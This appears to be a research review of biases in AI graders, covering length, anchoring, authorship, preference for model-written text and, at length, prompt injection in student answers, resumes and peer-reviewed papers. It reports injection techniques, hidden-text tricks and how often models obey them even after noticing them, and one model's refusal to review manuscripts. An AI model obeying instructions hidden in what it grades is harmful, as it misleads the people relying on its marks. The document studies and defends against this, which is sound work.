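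But such training does not always produce a preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using solutions that a model had rewritten to be two to three times as long. DeBERTa picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, scored 81% with concise correct solutions and 56% with wordy ones. A correction designed to cancel the influence of length raised its score with wordy solutions to 76% without lowering its score with concise ones. The same correction left DeBERTa at about 46% on both kinds, no better than guessing, so DeBERTa had apparently relied almost entirely on length.

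In an exam, length is often legitimate evidence of quality. A student who develops three arguments needs more words than a student who develops one, and in the British psychology study human markers also tended to give longer work higher marks. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that the overall marks Llama 3.1 70B gave to American school essays correlated with length at 0.47, less strongly than human marks did. They take this as a sign that the model kept closer to the rubric, but the weaker correlation could equally mean that the model missed some of what made the longer essays better.

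A well-behaved grader gives credit for what extra words add to an answer, not for length. At least one scoring system built on a language model comes close to this. In the padding tests of *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), only new and meaningful content raised the score. Restating the scenario in the question had no effect, and pasting the whole answer in twice lowered the score by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

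The best-known remedy for length bias is the length-controlled win rate, which statistically removes the effect of length from comparisons between chatbots and brings the rankings closer to human ones. With student essays, it might also take away credit for the content that made an essay long. A safer approach is to test the grader on padded copies of real answers before using it.

### Earlier submissions and earlier marks

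When a teacher pastes one essay after another into the same chat, every earlier essay and grade remains part of the model's input. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested the effect on grades with 50 reading reports from a graduate course in software engineering in Hong Kong. Grok 4.1 Fast graded each report in a fresh session, then all of them in one long session in alphabetical order, and then again in reverse order. The researchers ran each arrangement three times and averaged the grades.

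Grades from both long sessions differed significantly from those given in fresh sessions. The ranking of the students also changed, so a student's rank depended partly on whose reports came earlier. On a measure of consistency where 1 means the same relative standing, the fresh sessions and the alphabetical session scored 0.374, while repeated gradings without history never scored below 0.67.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the model was better at finding weak work in fresh sessions. It placed 42% of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth, against 33% and 25% in the long sessions. But these percentages are consistent with a total of only twelve weak reports, in which case the difference is one or two reports. With the cut-off widened to the bottom 40%, fresh sessions did no better than the reverse-order session. The evidence that grades changed is much stronger than the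 evidence that they became less accurate.

A grader should give a report the same grade whatever came before it. Models don't reliably do this, so the remedy is to start a new session. Zhou and colleagues advise starting one for each batch of submissions, but their own results support starting one for each submission, as the Estonian researchers did. Nobody in this study tested whether telling the model to ignore the history helps.

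Such instructions have a mixed record with a related problem, which is that an earlier mark for the same work can influence the new one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

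The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one of the texts, and neither reduced the effect of the earlier score. That score lowered the new one by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard it, and 0.63 when the model had to reason step by step. On a different task, sorting business messages into three categories, a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%, and the warning removed this loss. Leaving the earlier mark out of the prompt is more dependable than either remedy. A genuine earlier mark carries some information about the work, but a second marker who is guided by it is no longer an independent check.

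### The author's standing

A grader may also see who wrote the work. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models score 500 abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, such as clarity and originality. The models then scored the same abstracts twice more, once with an impressive invented CV for the first author and once with a weak one. In a separate test, the researchers put the name of a famous scientist on each of 1,000 abstracts.

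The weak CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering scores. Famous names raised scores less consistently, and impressive CVs had the smallest effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did not significantly raise scores for an impressive CV but was among the models that lowered them most for a weak one. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected. All four models are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

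The design also makes the size of the effects uncertain. Many abstracts already had top scores, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Almost any change to a prompt moves some scores, and work picked for its extreme scores tends to score closer to the middle when it is graded again. A comparison with a neutral CV would have shown how much of the change came from the author's standing.

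A well-behaved grader would score an abstract the same whoever wrote it. Sajeva and Merialdo tested no remedy, but the obvious one is to remove names, affiliations and CVs before grading, as many exam boards and journals already do for human markers. Removing these details is harder in hiring, where the CV is the submission, and it still leaves clues in the writing itself, such as dialect or non-native phrasing.

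## Do models favour text written by models?

An unnamed submission can still show signs of who or what wrote it, such as the style of a language model. Models choose model-written text over human text more often than people do. When a model gives model-written text a higher grade, it may be favouring its own output beyond what quality explains, which is called self-preference, or it may be favouring text by any language model. The text may also be better by the rubric, in which case the higher grade is correct.

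If an employer's grader has self-preference, applicants gain by guessing which model the employer uses. If models instead share a preference for model-written text, applicants can use any chatbot to gain an advantage over people who write for themselves. The evidence for a shared preference is fairly strong, while most of the apparent self-preference disappears under closer tests.

### Resumes

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 real resumes from before chatbots were common. Each contained a summary of the applicant, typically about 50 words long. Nine models each wrote a new summary for every resume, based on the rest of its text. Each model then acted as a resume screener and picked the stronger summary from its own and the applicant's.

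Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than the applicants'. After statistical controls for length, tone and other features of the writing, six of them had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. These figures are the rate at which a model chooses its own summary minus the rate at which it chooses the applicant's. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%.

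One objection is that the models rewrote and judged only the summary, not the whole resume, as the paper confirms. The rest of the resume was identical, but the graders never saw it, and the two summaries often contained different facts. In one sample, the applicant wants a customer service job and mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A recruiter who saw only these two texts would have good reason to pick GPT-4o's. The statistical controls capture such differences only roughly, because they measure things like types of words and overlap with the rest of the resume.

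A second version of the experiment addresses part of the objection. This time the models polished the applicant's own summary and were told not to add, remove or exaggerate anything. The table shows self-preference in both versions, calculated by applying the paper's formula to its regression results.

| Model | Wrote a new summary | Polished the applicant's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
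| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |

The preference shrinks but stays large, so extra facts can't explain all of it. Some of the remaining preference may be deserved, because the models were told to make the summaries clearer. Human readers are a better check on that. Xu and colleagues had 18 people compare summaries from the first version without knowing who wrote them. The three models tested kept choosing their own summaries even where people thought the applicant's was better. But each person read only 30 pairs, so this is suggestive at best.

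Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, the grader received ten summaries, one human-written and one model-written for each of five people, and chose four for interview. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If 60% more likely means 1.6 times as likely, model-written summaries took about 2.5 of the four places at that end of the range, compared with an average of 2 if the grader had no preference. Here too the grader saw only summaries and no job description. A screener that reads whole resumes would probably show a smaller effect, unless applicants also have a model rewrite the rest of the resume.

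The paper calls all of this self-preference, but comparing a model's own text with a person's can't show whether the model prefers its own text or model-written text in general. Comparisons between models help separate the two. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not. With the same controls as before, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 percentage points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's, while Llama showed little preference either way. So the large figures probably reflect a general preference for model-written summaries, plus a smaller and less consistent self-preference.

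### A preference that models share

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested the shared preference more directly. They used 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, each described once by a person and once by each of five models. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. People also chose between the human descriptions and those by two of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each group chose the model's text.

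| Kind of text | People, GPT-4's text | Models, GPT-4's text | People, GPT-3.5's text | Models, GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People mostly preferred the human product descriptions, so the models' choices are hard to explain by quality as ordinary readers see it. For abstracts and film summaries, people often liked GPT-4's text too, and the gap between people and models was only 12 to 17 points. There was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are unreliable because only 13 research assistants took part, about six for each kind of text. A grader following a rubric could also, in principle, disagree with their taste and be right.

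The same five models wrote the texts and chose between them, so we can also test whether a model favours its own writing. This was the main question of Żatuchin's re-analysis of 21,828 valid choices. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. The difference, which is the premium for a model's own text, was 1.3 percentage points for product descriptions, −1.0 for abstracts, 5.4 for films and 1.9 overall.

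To test whether a premium of 1.9 points could be chance, Żatuchin shuffled which model's text counted as each grader's own. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 gave a premium at least as large. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a true premium of five points but can't reliably detect one below about three. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Any self-preference in these five models, all from 2024 or earlier, is therefore much smaller than their shared preference for model-written text. The result bears on the business of Żatuchin's company, which measures how AI systems describe brands, but others can recompute it from the public data.

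The same calculation gave a much larger premium, 14.8 points, for an experiment by Tan and colleagues. Models answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a model, and relied more on passages they had written themselves. But a model's own passage repeats the answer it would have given anyway, so the models may have relied on it because they agreed with it rather than because they wrote it. Agreement may be the more serious problem when a model grades factual questions, because a model that gets a question wrong may give full marks to a student who makes the same mistake.

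Familiarity could explain why models share a preference for text written by models. A language model estimates how probable each next word is, and text by other models tends to consist of probable words. In research that Żatuchin reviews, Wataoka and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to more predictable text, whoever wrote it. If that is the cause, models would also favour people who write in a conventional, polished style and mark down those with an unusual one.

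### How much self-preference is left?

In much of the research on self-preference, models compare their own answers with those of other models. A model that wrongly picks its own answer may be biased towards it, or it may be bad at judging that question. These causes are easy to confuse, because a model that couldn't answer a question correctly will often have trouble recognising a correct answer.

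Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a sanity check to separate them. It starts from comparisons where the researchers have decided which answer is better, and describes the grader's bias with a formula:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × (1 − recognised merit)

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer is better. Unearned credit is the probability that the grader chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, and recognised merit is the probability that it does so when its answer is better.

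Suppose accuracy is 0.5, unearned credit 0.4 and recognised merit 0.9. The grader wrongly chooses its own answer in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. It chooses its own answer 65% of the time and should do so 50% of the time.

The unearned credit of 0.40 may not all be favouritism. To check, Roytburg and colleagues replace the grader's own poor answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same opponent. If the grader picks this equally poor answer 35% of the time, then 0.35 of the 0.40 doesn't depend on whose answer it is, and only the remaining 0.05 is self-preference.

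They applied this check to experiments from four earlier papers, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the results were still statistically significant, but a large sample can make even a small effect significant. In 44% of the experiments, there was no self-preference, or the grader was harder on its own answers than on others'. For example, GPT-4 chose its own poor summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49% of the time, but other models' poor summaries 67%.

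The remainder varied by task. Almost nothing was left in mathematics, but about a fifth remained on open-ended instructions and about a third on questions that test truthfulness. Self-preference is therefore a greater concern when a model grades essays than when it grades mathematics. Some large models also kept a clear self-preference. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more than it chose other models' wrong answers.

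The check is less reliable on these open-ended tasks because other models decided which answer was better. Two answers that lost to the same opponent may also differ in quality, although the results held up when the researchers matched the answers more closely. Because the replacement answers also came from models, the check can't show whether models prefer model-written text to human text.

Other research that Żatuchin reviews is also mixed. Yang and colleagues had 20 graders compare their own answers with equally good ones, and eight favoured their own while nine favoured the others. Several experiments found that models favour text by other models from the same family, by roughly 3 to 12 points. This could matter where students and their school use different products from the same developer.

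### Student essays and admissions

There is less evidence on student work. Giving a model-written essay full marks doesn't by itself prove bias, because a model may well meet the top level of a school rubric. The Estonian rubric that Karjus and colleagues used, for example, gives a third of its points for spelling, punctuation and formatting. A fair test would compare a grader's marks with those of people who read the same essays without knowing who wrote them.

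Human readers may disfavour model-written text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme forbade applicants to use AI, but a commercial detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants in 2025. The detector flagged fewer than 1% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the 2025 figure.

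Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity, and most of all for international applicants. But GPT-5 mini, itself a language model, scored the essays, so a shared preference for model-written text may have inflated the gain. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the grammar score depends on the number and severity of errors, which leaves little room for preference. The model also gave lower scores to essays that admissions officers thought were very likely AI-written, though not as low as the officers did.

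Applicants with AI-written essays were nevertheless less likely to get in. After adjusting for about 400 facts about each applicant, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. When they also adjusted for the quality of the essays, the estimate rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical applicant who used AI. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of these results.

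An experiment with five admissions officers supports the explanation that readers penalise AI writing. The officers rated up to 100 essays each for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. The detector classified half of the essays as AI-written. The officers told the two kinds apart better than chance, but about a third of the essays they rated as more likely AI than human were human-written. They gave lower quality ratings to essays they thought more likely to be AI-written than to others with similar model scores. Among essays they suspected equally, whether AI had really written them made no detectable difference to the quality ratings. An applicant whose own writing resembles a chatbot's would thus be marked down as much as one who used a chatbot.

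### When is a high mark an error?

Authorship doesn't matter to a shop that wants the best product description, but it matters for an exam grade, which is meant to measure a person. If a student copies an essay from a chatbot and it meets the top level of every criterion, a grader that gives it full marks has applied the rubric correctly, but the mark is not a valid measure of the student. A less biased grader would give the same mark. Changing how students produce the work would help, for example by having them write under supervision.

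But if the essay doesn't meet those levels and the grader was swayed by its style, that is a grading error whoever wrote the essay. A matched-pair test can reveal this error. A model rewords a student's essay without changing the content, and the grader marks both versions. The reworded version may deserve a higher mark for vocabulary, but the mark for argument should stay the same. The experiment with polished resume summaries comes close to such a test, although it used one overall choice rather than marks on separate criteria.

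Taking marks off for suspected AI use would not fix either problem. The admissions officers often suspected people who had done their own writing. A grader should mark the text by the rubric and report any suspicion separately, so a person can look into it.

How much AI help matters also depends on what the work is for. A resume summary is rarely a test of writing, so an applicant for an accounting job who has a chatbot polish it isn't misleading anyone about their accounting skills. The employer would be wrong to treat the polish as a qualification. Admissions essays are harder to judge. Isley and colleagues point out that applicants had help from teachers and mentors long before chatbots, and that AI may let some people express their own ideas more clearly. But it also weakens the link between the essay and the applicant's own writing ability. A university has to decide whether it wants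 to measure the applicant's ideas or their writing ability before anyone can say whether a high mark is wrong.

The harm to others depends on how the grades are used. One student's undeserved mark does not harm the others in an exam with fixed standards, but it can keep someone else from getting an interview when a shortlist has only four places.

### Remedies

Xu and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, an instruction telling graders to focus on the quality of a resume's content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. They also tried a majority vote among the grader and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had little or no self-preference. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the grader's preference for its own summaries over human ones.

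| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction helped a lot with Llama and only a little with DeepSeek-V3. The vote reduced the bias more, though much of that reduction may be due to chance. If the two small models chose at random, they would outvote the large model in a quarter of the cases, which alone would halve any preference. GPT-4o's 82% would fall to 41% without the panel being any better at judging resumes. Xu and colleagues report only how far the bias fell, not whether the panel picked the better summaries more often.

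Another common suggestion is to ask the grader to reason step by step before its verdict, which earlier research found reduces self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and got inconsistent results. Some Qwen models showed more self-preference with reasoning than without it. On mathematics problems, for example, Qwen 2.5 14B showed no self-preference without reasoning, but with reasoning it chose its own wrong answers 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

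Other remedies try to hide who wrote the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing would remove self-preference by disrupting a model's recognisable style. Roytburg and colleagues re-examined the reading-comprehension questions from that work and, with their control, found no self-preference in two of the three graders. Those two graders may have had little real self-preference to remove on these questions.

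A more thorough approach is to rewrite all submissions into one style before grading. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Żatuchin reviews, rewriting both answers into one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. It might also reduce a shared preference, since every text would then be in a model's wording. For student essays, though, rewriting would erase the spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure that the rubric covers, and it could make a muddled argument clearer. At most, rewriting could suit criteria that concern only content, and only after a check that it doesn't change the content.

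Researchers can also try to reduce self-preference by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They look for a pattern in the activations that goes with self-preference, then shift the activations away from it while the model grades. Roytburg and colleagues tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). Their later sanity check shows that the correction may act on the wrong thing unless the examples used to find the pattern separate self-preference from ordinary poor judgment. The method also requires access to the activations, which schools and employers don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

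## What happens when a submission contains instructions to the grader?

Some submissions contain text addressed to the grader, such as a request for full marks. Researchers call this prompt injection. It raises the grades that many models give, often by a large amount, and warning the grader in advance only partly prevents this. Job applicants already try it. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* on a study that found hidden instructions in 1% of 200,000 resumes.

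### Why it works

A language model that grades work receives the rubric and the submission as one stream of text. The software may put a label or quotation marks around the submission, but these are only more text, and nothing in the text establishes which part has authority. A teacher who finds a request for full marks in an essay knows that it came from the student, who has no right to decide the mark. A model has to work this out from context. Developers train models to do so, but the training doesn't always succeed.

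The same problem can arise in court. Techdirt quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, who warned that a model summarising a court filing may not distinguish the court's instructions from instructions that one party has hidden in the filing.

People may never see the inserted text, because a writer can make it invisible on the page. The software that prepares a file for a model often extracts the characters without their colour or size, so a hidden sentence looks to the model like any other. A model can also notice suspicious text and still act on it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that only software could read. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to prepare worked answers. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

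### How much do marks rise?

*You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, Michigan State University, 2026) is the most detailed test on student work. The researchers collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five models graded the answers by a rubric, with and without inserted text. The researchers assumed that an ordinary exam candidate wouldn't know the question, the rubric or the model in advance, so they reused the same inserted text for different questions. On average, 56.9% of attempts raised the score by any amount, which the researchers counted as success.

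Some of the inserted texts were commands, and others misled the grader with false examples of grading. The table shows how often each kind raised the score. The first column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four subjects, and the other columns give averages. The warning and the filter are defences the researchers tried.

| Grader | Commands, no defence | Commands, warning | Commands, filter | False examples, warning | False examples, filter |
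|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64–99% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84–91% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 10% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39–92% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The commands in this table are simple and were written by people. With no defence, they always raised the score Llama gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale, depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored nearly all of them, but false examples raised its score in 20% to 72% of attempts. Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models generally resist attacks better than the two small open models, Qwen and Llama. However, commands worked more often on Gemini 3 Flash than on Qwen3-4B in three of the four subjects.

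A score can also rise because a model's marks vary slightly between gradings, so the lowest success rates may be mostly noise. But noise can't explain the large gains. Commands raised Gemini 3 Flash's marks by 20% to 76% of the scale on average.

In Estonia, Karjus and colleagues added the same sentence to 100 randomly chosen grade 9 essays and had GPT-4.1 grade them with a prompt that had no protection against this. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The average gain is almost a quarter of the scale and more than twice the model's usual error on these essays, though the researchers describe most of the gains as small. They call the test unsystematic, and it covers only one model and one sentence.

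They also expect a human reviewer to catch most such attempts. This is plausible for a visible sentence in an essay that somebody reads, but less so for hidden text, or where people re-mark only a sample of the answers.

### Warnings and filters

The easiest defence is to tell the grader in the prompt that the submission may contain instructions, which it must not follow. Li and colleagues found that this warning made commands and false examples less successful, but most graders other than Claude still raised the score in more than 30% of attempts. The warning did little harm to honest students, since ordinary marks changed by less than 1% of the scale.

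The position of the warning may matter. Li and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B, meaning how strongly the model draws on each part of its input as it writes. An inserted command received more attention than the rubric. A warning placed before the student's answer cut attention to the command by 54.5%, while two other warnings, placed after the answer, cut it by 28% and 32%. With an early warning, the model has instructions for handling the answer before reading it. But the three warnings also differed in wording, and attention in one small model is only indirect evidence of how warnings affect marks.

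*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), a study of models that review scientific papers, reports that a warning lowered the success of hidden instructions by at most 5 percentage points on the susceptible models. The warning also lowered the scores of papers with nothing hidden in them, so a school or journal has to test a warning on honest work too.

A more effective defence is a filter, a second model that checks each submission and holds back any that seem to contain an injection. The best filter that Li and colleagues tested, PIGuard, caught 94% of the handwritten commands, 88% of the commands that another model had refined, and 78% of the false examples. The next best caught 96% of the handwritten commands but only 7% of the refined ones and 3% of the false examples. A filter that recognises familiar attacks may therefore miss almost all unfamiliar ones.

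Even with PIGuard, up to 23% of attempts raised the score. For Gemini, the figure for commands was 22%, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that misses only 6% of them. Ordinary variation in Gemini's marks may explain the difference. The results hold only if every answer the filter catches gets the mark it would have had without the inserted text. In practice, somebody has to remove that text and have the answer graded again.

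Filters also flag honest work. The published figures imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.4% of ordinary answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exam answers contain an inserted command, the same share as in the resume study. The filter would catch about 94 of them and also flag about 40 honest answers, so roughly three in ten flags would be false. A school that gave every flagged answer a zero would punish dozens of innocent students.

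A simpler check compares the text in the file with what a person can see on the page. It finds hidden text without interpreting it, but misses instructions in plain view.

None of these defences stops people from writing to please the grader, which involves no instruction that a filter could find. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average.

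### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. They came from 14 universities in eight countries and were mostly in computer science, according to The Japan Times. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the journal Nature then found 18 such papers in its own search, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. All were preprints, papers that authors post online themselves, often before peer review. Gibney (2025) reported in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* that some would be withdrawn.

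Some authors defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. Hidden text can catch these reviewers by making the model leave some harmless sign in the review, without asking for praise.

It is unclear whether the instructions in these papers worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found no clear benefit, because the model already gave the paper a very positive review without it. Other experiments show that hidden text can work. In *SafeReview* (2026), it raised AI reviewers' average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. The gain was 4.26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking but only 0.31 for DeepReviewer-14B, a model built for reviewing. Some newer models are less affected. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*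 (2026) reports strong effects on several models but a much weaker one on GPT-5.4.

Hidden text can also make the written comments worse. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, planted flaws in a urology paper and had three older, smaller models review it. With hidden praise in the paper, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all, and the share of reviews that found all the planted flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Both the author who cheats this way and the editor therefore get a less useful review. Telling the models to be stricter did not solve the problem.

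In a larger experiment, models often followed hidden instructions even when they noticed them. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, had four models recommend accepting or rejecting 180 medical manuscripts. They then hid instructions in each manuscript to give the opposite recommendation. The models changed their recommendation 84.4% of the time, and 76.8% when the prompt warned them. With the warning, DeepSeek-V3 recognised the hidden text in 61.1% of the manuscripts but changed its recommendation on 99.4%. Claude Opus 4 recognised it in 98.8% and changed its recommendation on 38.9%.

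These totals measure sabotage more than cheating, because the models had accepted most manuscripts at first and the hidden instruction was therefore usually to reject, which an author would not want. In the 77 reviews where the instruction was to accept, the warning reduced the number of changed recommendations from 58 to 31. So the warning may help more against cheating authors than the paper's conclusion suggests, although 77 reviews from four very different models is a small sample. The researchers also didn't repeat the reviews without hidden text, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation.

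### How conferences and publishers responded

*Publication Ethics*, a July 2025 statement by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls it scientific misconduct to hide text in a paper to get a favourable AI review. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models for their reviews, but the statement says that this does not excuse the authors. It compares them to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and reported the authors to the conference's oversight bodies. They did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

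The rules for 2026 are stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the conference to reject all of an author's submissions, even if some of the authors didn't know about the attempt. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, also prohibits such attempts in its handbook. Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. Lin notes that Elsevier prohibits it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

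ICML also used hidden text to catch reviewers who used a language model after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that each paper carried an invisible instruction to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and a person checked each flagged review. The conference then rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers.

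Before the submission deadline, the organisers tested leading models, and most followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Models may resist more often when told to change a verdict, which is a bigger request than adding a harmless phrase. But the result shows that leading models in early 2026 still often followed instructions in the documents they were reading.

### What should a grader do?

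A grader should treat everything in a submission as material to judge, not as instructions to follow. If it finds an inserted instruction, it should grade the genuine work as if the instruction were absent, report what it found, and leave any penalty to a person. ICML divides the work similarly among people. Its reviewers must judge a paper only by its contents and report possible violations to the area chair, who oversees the reviews. The conference chairs and oversight committee investigate and decide on sanctions.

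Students still have a reason not to try this, even if a failed attempt doesn't lower their mark, because the grader's report can lead to a penalty. A person can first ask the student what happened. If the grader lowers the mark on its own, the mark no longer measures the work, and the student may never learn why it is low. In the Michigan State data, with the warning in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked answers lower by about 3% of the scale when they contained an inserted command. This could be a hidden penalty, or the irrelevant text may have made the answers worse.

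A model can also refuse to grade the submission. In the medical experiment, Claude Opus 4 declined to review 19 of the manuscripts, citing ethical violations. Refusing is better than following the hidden text, but it is less useful than grading the work and reporting the text, because a refusal gives the editor no assessment of the research and penalises an author who may not have written the text.

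If a submission contains instructions to the grader, its grade should be provisional, because models often follow inserted instructions even when they recognise them. The grader's report should quote the inserted text and give its location, without guessing at the motive. Someone then has to open the original file, because the grader may be unable to tell whether the text was visible on the page. Once a person has confirmed that the text isn't part of the work, the safest procedure is to remove it and grade the rest in a fresh session.

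### Hard cases

A student writing an essay about prompt injection may quote an inserted instruction as an example. The grader should assess the quotation as part of the essay's argument. A school that rejects everything its filter flags would punish the student for the choice of topic. The grader should not obey the instruction whether or not the example is sincere, so a student gains nothing by disguising a real attempt as an example. The student's motive matters only when the grader decides whether to report the instruction. It should report an instruction that has no connection to the argument, but not an example that the essay introduces and discusses.

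A person may not be responsible for an instruction hidden in the work they submit. BoingBoing (2025) reported that one of the 2025 preprints went back online with a note saying that one author had added the hidden text without his co-authors' knowledge. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) describes a history professor who hid text in an exam question to catch students who used AI. A student who copied that question above an honest answer could include the hidden text by accident.

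In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper containing the text because he thought its authors had put it there. He withdrew the objection after he found hidden text in a second paper and read about the practice online. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers. A grader that automatically gave a zero for hidden instructions would have made Auer's mistake on every paper, with nobody to correct it.

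These traps only work if models obey hidden text. A grader that reports the text instead would alert a dishonest reviewer to the trap, making it harder for the conference to catch them. But a grader can't reliably distinguish an organiser's hidden instructions from an author's, so if it obeys hidden instructions from organisers, authors can manipulate it too. An institution that wants to instruct a grader can do so in the prompt.

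Students sometimes write honest notes to the marker, saying that an answer continues on the last page or asking the marker to ignore a first attempt. The grader should treat these notes as information about where the work is. Whether a student may withdraw a first attempt depends on the exam's rules, so the grader should follow those rules and not the note. If the rules don't cover the case, the grader can mark both attempts and let a person choose.

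A note may also ask for leniency, for example because the student was ill or has dyslexia. The grader can't verify this and has no authority to grant an allowance. It should mark the work by the rubric and pass the note to someone who can decide, without describing it as an attempt to manipulate the mark.

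## Are dialect speakers and second-language writers graded fairly?

Whether a grader should take marks off for dialect or non-native phrasing depends on what the test measures. In a test of standard written English, students have to show that they can write it. History and science tests usually don't require this, so a student who correctly explains the cause of a war deserves the marks in any English a reader can understand. In experiments, models lowered essay marks for informal and non-native wording even when the prompt told them to ignore it. Models also treat African American English differently from standard English, but we don't know how much this changes students' marks.

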